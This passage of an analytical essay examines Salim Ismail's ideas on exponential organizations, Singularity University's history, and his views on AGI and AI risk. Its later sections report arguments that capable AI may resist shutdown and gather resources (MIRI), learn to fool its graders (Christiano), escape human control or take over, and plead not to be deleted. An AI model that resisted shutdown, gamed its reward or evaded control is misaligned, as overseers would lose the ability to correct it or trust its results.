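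Ismail's main subject is now AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. His new online book, also called *The Organizational Singularity*, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that companies exist because managers can often coordinate work more cheaply than a market can. Finding suppliers, negotiating with them and checking their work cost money. Ismail argues that AI is pushing the cost of coordination towards zero, so the reason for having a traditional company "collapses". In his account, the company becomes a legal shell with a purpose, in which agents do most of the routine work and people set limits and handle exceptions.

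Coase's theory does not lead to that conclusion. He argued that a company does a job itself when coordinating it inside costs less than buying it outside, so the choice depends on the difference between the two costs. AI can lower both. If agents make a huge organisation easier to run, companies could grow larger. Ismail has a stronger case when he says that AI threatens jobs that consist mostly of passing on information and approving routine requests.

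Ismail's practical advice is more careful than his theory. He tells companies with up to 50 employees to redesign everything at once. He tells larger ones to have a team of three to five people build a small AI-based version of part of the business, then move work to it one process at a time as it proves better. OpenExO's *10X Shift Workshop Recap* (2026) describes how about 80 people practised this in April. They learned to break a process such as invoice approval into tasks, rate each from 1 (only a person should do it) to 5 (an agent can do it unsupervised), and automate the highest-rated first. The book also advises companies to test every change an agent makes to its own work before using it. Starting with a small trial is good advice, since a company can abandon it without losing much.

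OpenExO's *Organizational Singularity Summary* (2026) predicts that companies that treat AI as a tool will fail. Frey (2026) reports Ismail's claim that the surviving companies will perform a hundred times better than the rest, whereas ten times was enough in 2014. Digital Journal's *How freaked out do you want to be?* reports that Ismail told a conference in Toronto, run by the accounting firm KPMG, that most organisations won't survive the next decade in their current form. The qualifier "in their current form" makes this prediction fairly safe, because most organisations change within ten years anyway.

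To his credit, Ismail includes awkward evidence in the book. In one survey, only 27% of executives said AI had met their expectations for return on investment, and Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months but could not link the spending to new features. He blames companies for adding AI to old ways of working. He may be right, but he and Nagpal explained General Electric's failure in much the same way.

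### The school after Ismail

Singularity University also bought Singularity Hub, a technology news site, in 2012, and licensed partners in several countries to hold summits and courses under its name. The business school INSEAD agreed to develop executive courses with it. In a 2017 summit brochure from SingularityU Canada, a director at Deloitte in the Netherlands recalls that what stuck with him was the comparison of thirty steps with thirty doublings.

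The school began as a nonprofit. In 2012 it started converting into a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose, and the new company took over the name in 2013. Ismail had stopped running the school more than a year before the conversion began.

Nikola Danaylov, who runs a blog and podcast about the singularity, attacked Singularity University's business model in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2015), summing it up as "Create scarcity to sell abundance". He said the school kept hundreds of recorded lectures from the public for fear that people would stop paying to attend, while Stanford and MIT put courses online for free. He also applied the school's own arithmetic to its goal of helping a billion people within ten years. With yearly doubling, it should have reached at least 125 million by its seventh year, and he saw no sign of that. Ismail had told him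 that the school was not an exponential organization.

Danaylov may have held a grudge, since he mentions that Singularity Hub never called him back about a writing job. He also guessed wrongly that the school was preparing to sell itself, most likely to Google. But his point about the lectures is hard to answer. Rob Nail, the chief executive, phoned him a day and a half later and said some of his points were good and some bad, but didn't say which.

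Bloomberg Businessweek reported in February 2018 that Google had ended its grant of $1.5 million a year to Singularity University, and that the school had suspended its summer course and cut staff. Some of the faculty were unhappy with the focus on profit. But the school also raised $32 million from investors, including Boeing. These events came about seven years after Ismail's time in charge. The magazine also reported allegations of sexual harassment, theft and discrimination at the school.

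The school, now usually called Singularity, still runs the Executive Program, which costs $15,900 a place and admits up to 120 people. The next class is in May 2027. A full class paying the list price would bring in about $1.9 million. Diamandis leads the school's most exclusive programme, Abundance360, a year-round membership for founders, executives and investors.

### How much influence?

The ideas reached many people. Singularity says its Executive Program has more than 15,000 alumni, but that would fill 125 classes of 120, or more than seven a year since 2009, so the figure may include other courses. OpenExO calls *Exponential Organizations* one of the best-selling business books ever but gives no sales figure. Large consulting firms have taken up the language. The school has worked with Deloitte, and KPMG had Ismail open its technology symposium (KPMG, 2025). EY's *Doesn't incremental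 innovation need to keep pace with exponential opportunities?* uses vocabulary similar to the school's and the same illustration of thirty steps. It doesn't credit the school, but the illustration is simple enough that EY could have found it elsewhere.

The start-ups have done less than the school hoped, and neither Getaround nor Matternet has come close to helping a billion people. Getaround, which lets people rent out their own cars, came out of the school's first summer. It went public in December 2022 and closed its US business in February 2025, but kept the European business it had bought in 2019. Matternet, which a group at the school started in 2011, delivers medical samples and other small goods by drone. In 2022 it won US approval for its aircraft design, which was a technical achievement.

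There is less evidence that companies changed their decisions, especially about AI. Paul Polman, then head of Unilever, said that he had made the book required reading for senior managers and that the company was applying many of its principles. Filene's *Salim Ismail*, a speaker's biography, credits his firms with billions of dollars in returns for clients such as Procter & Gamble and Visa, but does not explain the calculation. Ismail and Nagpal wrote that their scores had prompted some large companies to change, but did not name any. Singularity reports that over 80% of its participants applied what they had learned, a measure that could include minor changes as well as new strategies.

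In 2015 Singularity University and the website Big Think surveyed 1,283 US executives, with questions based partly on Ismail's book. The school reported that the executives expected 3D printing and new materials to disrupt business most in the next three years. Most of them had probably never attended the school, so the survey is weak evidence about its graduates, but it suggests that exponential thinking had not yet made AI a priority for American managers. Companies began buying AI in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. By then nearly every consultant was recommending AI, so any separate effect of Ismail's teaching is very hard to find.

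## What Ismail says about AGI and its risks

Singularity University taught that technology brings "promise and peril", a phrase from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Its summer course covered risks as well as policy, law and ethics, but Vivek Wadhwa, who later oversaw the school's academic work, said it hardly taught the singularity itself. A student could therefore learn a good deal about people misusing technology without learning much about machines that people might fail to control.

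Kurzweil's own work on the dangers of technology was mostly about engineered germs. He advised the US Army on the subject, and in 2005 he and the computer scientist Bill Joy criticised the US government for publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus. He wanted scientists to be able to read a new virus's genome, design a treatment and produce it before the disease spread far. Covid-19 tested this idea. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the genome's publication in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, after trials. By then the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people.

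Faster defence would work even less well against AI, as Kurzweil admitted in the same book. He thought no purely technical safeguard would contain a superior intelligence, because it would find a way round anything a lesser one designed. He hoped AI would emerge gradually from many projects in an open market and pick up human values on the way. Gradual progress would give people time to notice problems, but competition gives companies a reason not to stop and fix them.

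Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the school's AI and robotics track, had helped to write nanotechnology safety guidelines for the Foresight Institute, a think tank. The guidelines required self-copying machines to be unable to copy themselves in the open environment. Engineers can meet that rule by making a machine depend on an ingredient that nature doesn't supply. Software is harder to confine, since any suitable computer will run a copy.

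### The Singularity Summit and MIRI

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, from the Singularity Institute, a research group whose main subject was loss of control over AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000, and he, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had started the conference at Stanford in 2006. The sale included the institute's name, so the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following month.

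The two organisations drew on the same circle of people. Jacobstein spoke at the summit in 2007 and Diamandis in 2008. But the school mainly asked what people could achieve with AI, while MIRI asked how people could keep control of a machine that planned better than they did.

MIRI argues that a capable system has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even if nobody gave it those aims. It can't reach its goal if someone switches it off, and money and computing power help with almost any goal. If its designers specified the goal badly, they might be unable to correct it afterwards. Critics reply that this assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues one fixed goal, and that engineers don't have to build one. This objection makes the danger less certain, but someone still has to show that the machines companies build are different. The school's hopes for energy, health and education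 don't answer MIRI's argument, because they depend on AI doing what people want.

### Five kinds of intelligence

Ismail set out his view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can, in January 2026. He was speaking in Moonshots' *The 2026 Timeline* (2026), an episode of Diamandis's podcast, alongside the investor Dave Blundin and the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross. He divided intelligence into five kinds:

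1. Finding patterns in large amounts of data, as machine learning does.
2. Collective intelligence, which appears when many people or signals combine.
3. Evolution, which improves things by repeated trial.
4. Physical intelligence, the ability to move through a changing world. His example was the sea squirt, which digests its own brain once it has settled on a rock and no longer needs to move.
5. Conscious awareness.

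From this he concluded that AGI is "a completely complementary form of intelligence" and does not replicate the human kind. He illustrated this with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's idea that nobody can be the world's best artist, marine biologist and accountant at once, but an AI could have all three kinds of expertise and find connections between them.

The example partly undermines the conclusion. An AI with the skills of the best accountant replicates a human ability, and a company could use it in place of an accountant whether or not it also knows about whales. The list is also uneven, because evolution is a process that produces abilities, and language models already draw on collective intelligence by learning from text written by millions of people. But Ismail is right that a system can be far ahead of people at one kind of task and well behind at another, so a single date for "human-level"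 AI may mean little.

Ismail had been raising these doubts since February 2024, when he objected in Moonshots' *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech* that nobody can define intelligence or explain what it would mean for machines to "overtake" people. He also said that IQ tests cover only two of about twelve facets of intelligence. In October 2025, in Moonshots' *NVIDIA’s Most Powerful Chip, Robotics Milestone, and AGI by 2026*, he counted 14 definitions of AGI and no agreed test, and complained that people confuse fast computation with emotional, spatial, musical and spiritual intelligence. By January he had added his own claim about what AGI is. Despite his doubts about the term, he still thought AI was progressing quickly. He had argued in 2024 that it had already reached a singularity, in the sense that it was changing faster than people could absorb. That is a much weaker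 claim than Kurzweil's, because people can fail to keep up with a technology that is less intelligent than they are.

Wissner-Gross thought the argument over definitions was a distraction. "Benchmarks are our friend here," he said, because they force people to be exact about what they are discussing. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, has since shown both the usefulness and the limits of benchmarks. At launch, people could solve all of its environments, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

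Debating the meaning of "general" could not have measured that improvement. But someone still has to define AGI by deciding which tests, and which setup, would count. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, believed by September that AGI had arrived, according to the listings published with Moonshots' *Frontier Labs Want to Slow Down, OpenAI Delays Its 2026 IPO* (2026). Others can look at the same scores and disagree.

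Neither man's position settles how dangerous AI is. A system that can break into computer networks is a threat whether or not it thinks like a person, and MIRI's argument requires only that a machine plan well. If Ismail is right that AGI will be very different from a human mind, there is more reason to worry, because people predict each other's behaviour partly by imagining themselves in the other's place, and that would often fail with such a machine.

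### Could a machine be conscious?

The January group also discussed text that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 produced when a user asked it to simulate a computer's file system and open an untitled text file. The text included a plea not to delete the file, described as "the closest thing I have to a prayer". Wissner-Gross told the model that he heard it and would not forget it. Ismail disagreed: "This is not Sentience, it's simulation." He added that the simulation was convincing enough to change law, policy and culture, and he asked Wissner-Gross for evidence that could be proved wrong.

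Ismail said he saw no reason why a sufficiently complex machine could not become conscious, but that nobody has a test for consciousness. He recalled asking a NASA astronaut which existing system might suddenly become aware of itself. A couple of days later, the astronaut suggested traffic control. Ismail wondered how anyone would know if that had happened, and what such a system would do.

These views are compatible, but Ismail was too sure about the plea. If there is no test for consciousness, he can't rule it out, and Wissner-Gross can't confirm it. Ismail's better argument is that the plea is poor evidence, since a model trained on human writing, which includes many pleas and stories about trapped machines, would probably write one whether or not it was conscious. In practice he favours caution, and called it "a great moral path" to err on the side of treating machines as conscious. He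 also says please and thank you to chatbots, which he attributes to being Canadian.

Ismail did not say how far his caution should go. Being polite to an AI system takes almost no effort, but refusing to switch one off because it produces a request to stay on could have serious consequences.

### Failure modes and malicious users

Ismail takes some dangers seriously. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that models were beginning to find critical security flaws. Ismail took the vacancy as a sign that "the failure modes are not hypothetical" and expected concern about cyberattacks to grow quickly. A job advertisement is weak evidence of danger, since a company might create such a post for its reputation. Altman's statement is better evidence, because a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

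He was more direct when Diamandis suggested training models to value truth and respect sentient life, so that they would refuse to manipulate people. "I think you're wrong, Peter," Ismail said. He argued that someone with bad intentions could build an open model (one that anybody can download and alter), set it up to obey, and run it privately. This objection is strong because one company's careful training has no effect on models trained by others, and people can remove the safety training from a model they download.

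Wissner-Gross had a different objection to the same proposal, which was that an AI devoted to truth might take the Earth apart to build a better radio telescope. His scenario requires no malicious user and is much closer to MIRI's concern. A perfectly obedient AI would remove that danger but make Ismail's criminal more powerful, so a complete plan would have to deal with both bad users and disobedient machines.

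### Institutions and jobs

Ismail worries mainly about society. In the January episode he compared technological change to heating ice until it becomes water and then steam. His examples were money, which went from goats and seashells to paper and then to Bitcoin, and messages, which went from pigeons to post to tweets. At each stage, he said, things move faster and are harder to control, and "stable structures don't form in a vapor state". He cited Occupy Wall Street and the Arab Spring as movements that spread fast but built nothing lasting.

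The metaphor explains less than it seems to. Email is among the most stable structures on the internet and has used much the same basic standards since the early 1980s. The Arab Spring did lead to a democratic constitution in Tunisia in 2014, although the president suspended parliament seven years later. Wissner-Gross argued that technology makes life more stable for users by hiding the underlying changes, so that a passenger gets into a driverless car much as into any other. That is true of cars, but it doesn't address Ismail's worry about courts and elections, which have to deal with the changes directly.

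He put the case more strongly in an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, *The AI Comet Has Struck*, saying that about 50 institutions run the world and all of them are "dissolving". He argued that democracy is slow because leaders have to bring voters along, so impatient countries turn to strongmen who can make quick but possibly bad decisions. Voters choose strongmen for many other reasons, including prices, immigration and dislike of the last government, and he offered no way to separate these from the pace of technology. He accepted that society would go through a "very messy decade" before adapting to abundance. He used to think the world would end up like either *Star Trek* or *Mad Max*, but now thinks it is getting both at once.

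Ismail told the January audience that nobody should send a child to college, because colleges train people for work and "we have no idea what a job looks like in five years". He expects apprenticeships to replace degrees, and has predicted that his own son, then 14, won't go to university. But uncertainty about future jobs doesn't show that a degree will be useless in them, and a family that follows his advice will find the decision hard to undo if it turns out to be wrong.

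### Pauses and loss of control

If technology changes faster than institutions can adapt, people could speed up the institutions or slow down the technology. Slowing down became a mainstream proposal during 2026. In February, Ismail was a co-host when Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues (2026) discussed in *Ben Horowitz* whether anyone could or should pause AI. In June, the AI company Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause and warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement (Fortune, 2026). By then, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software.

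Ismail also took part in two September episodes of Moonshots about slowing AI down. The published descriptions list the topics but not which host argued what, so his position on a pause is unclear.

A more urgent warning came in November, when Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. His worry begins with how companies train their models. Training rewards high scores, which are only a stand-in for helpfulness. A model can raise its score by doing the job better or by fooling the grader, and Christiano thinks models are learning to fool the grader. This becomes harder to catch as models become more capable.

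Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to control it. He had earlier put the chance of AI escaping human control at up to 20%, according to DigiconAsia, and said the only hope was to make machines want not to harm people. Ismail's objection to Diamandis also applies to this hope, since a criminal would not train a model that way.

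Ismail attributes fear of AI in general to psychology. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the amygdala, a part of the brain that detects danger, makes people give ten times more attention to bad news than to good, and that Hollywood exploits this with films such as *The Terminator*. He said technology has actually improved human life, from spectacles to vaccines. The psychology may explain why the public fears robots, but it doesn't affect the strength of Christiano's argument, which is about how training works.

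Ismail's own account of the amygdala also supports caution. He said our ancestors ran from noises in the bushes because missing good news meant losing some fruit, while missing bad news killed them. The same reasoning is grounds for taking even a small chance of losing control of AI very seriously. His forecast of a messy decade followed by abundance also assumes that people will still be in charge when the decade ends, which Christiano and Hinton doubt.

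He seems comfortable giving AI more authority. In January he said his OpenExO community was trying to build an AI chief executive and hoped to have it working within two or three months. "I would way rather an AI be CEO than myself," he told his co-hosts. The experiment is small and OpenExO could presumably end it at any time, so little could go wrong. But a chief executive is judged largely by figures, and an AI in that job could, as Christiano described, improve the figures without improving the business.
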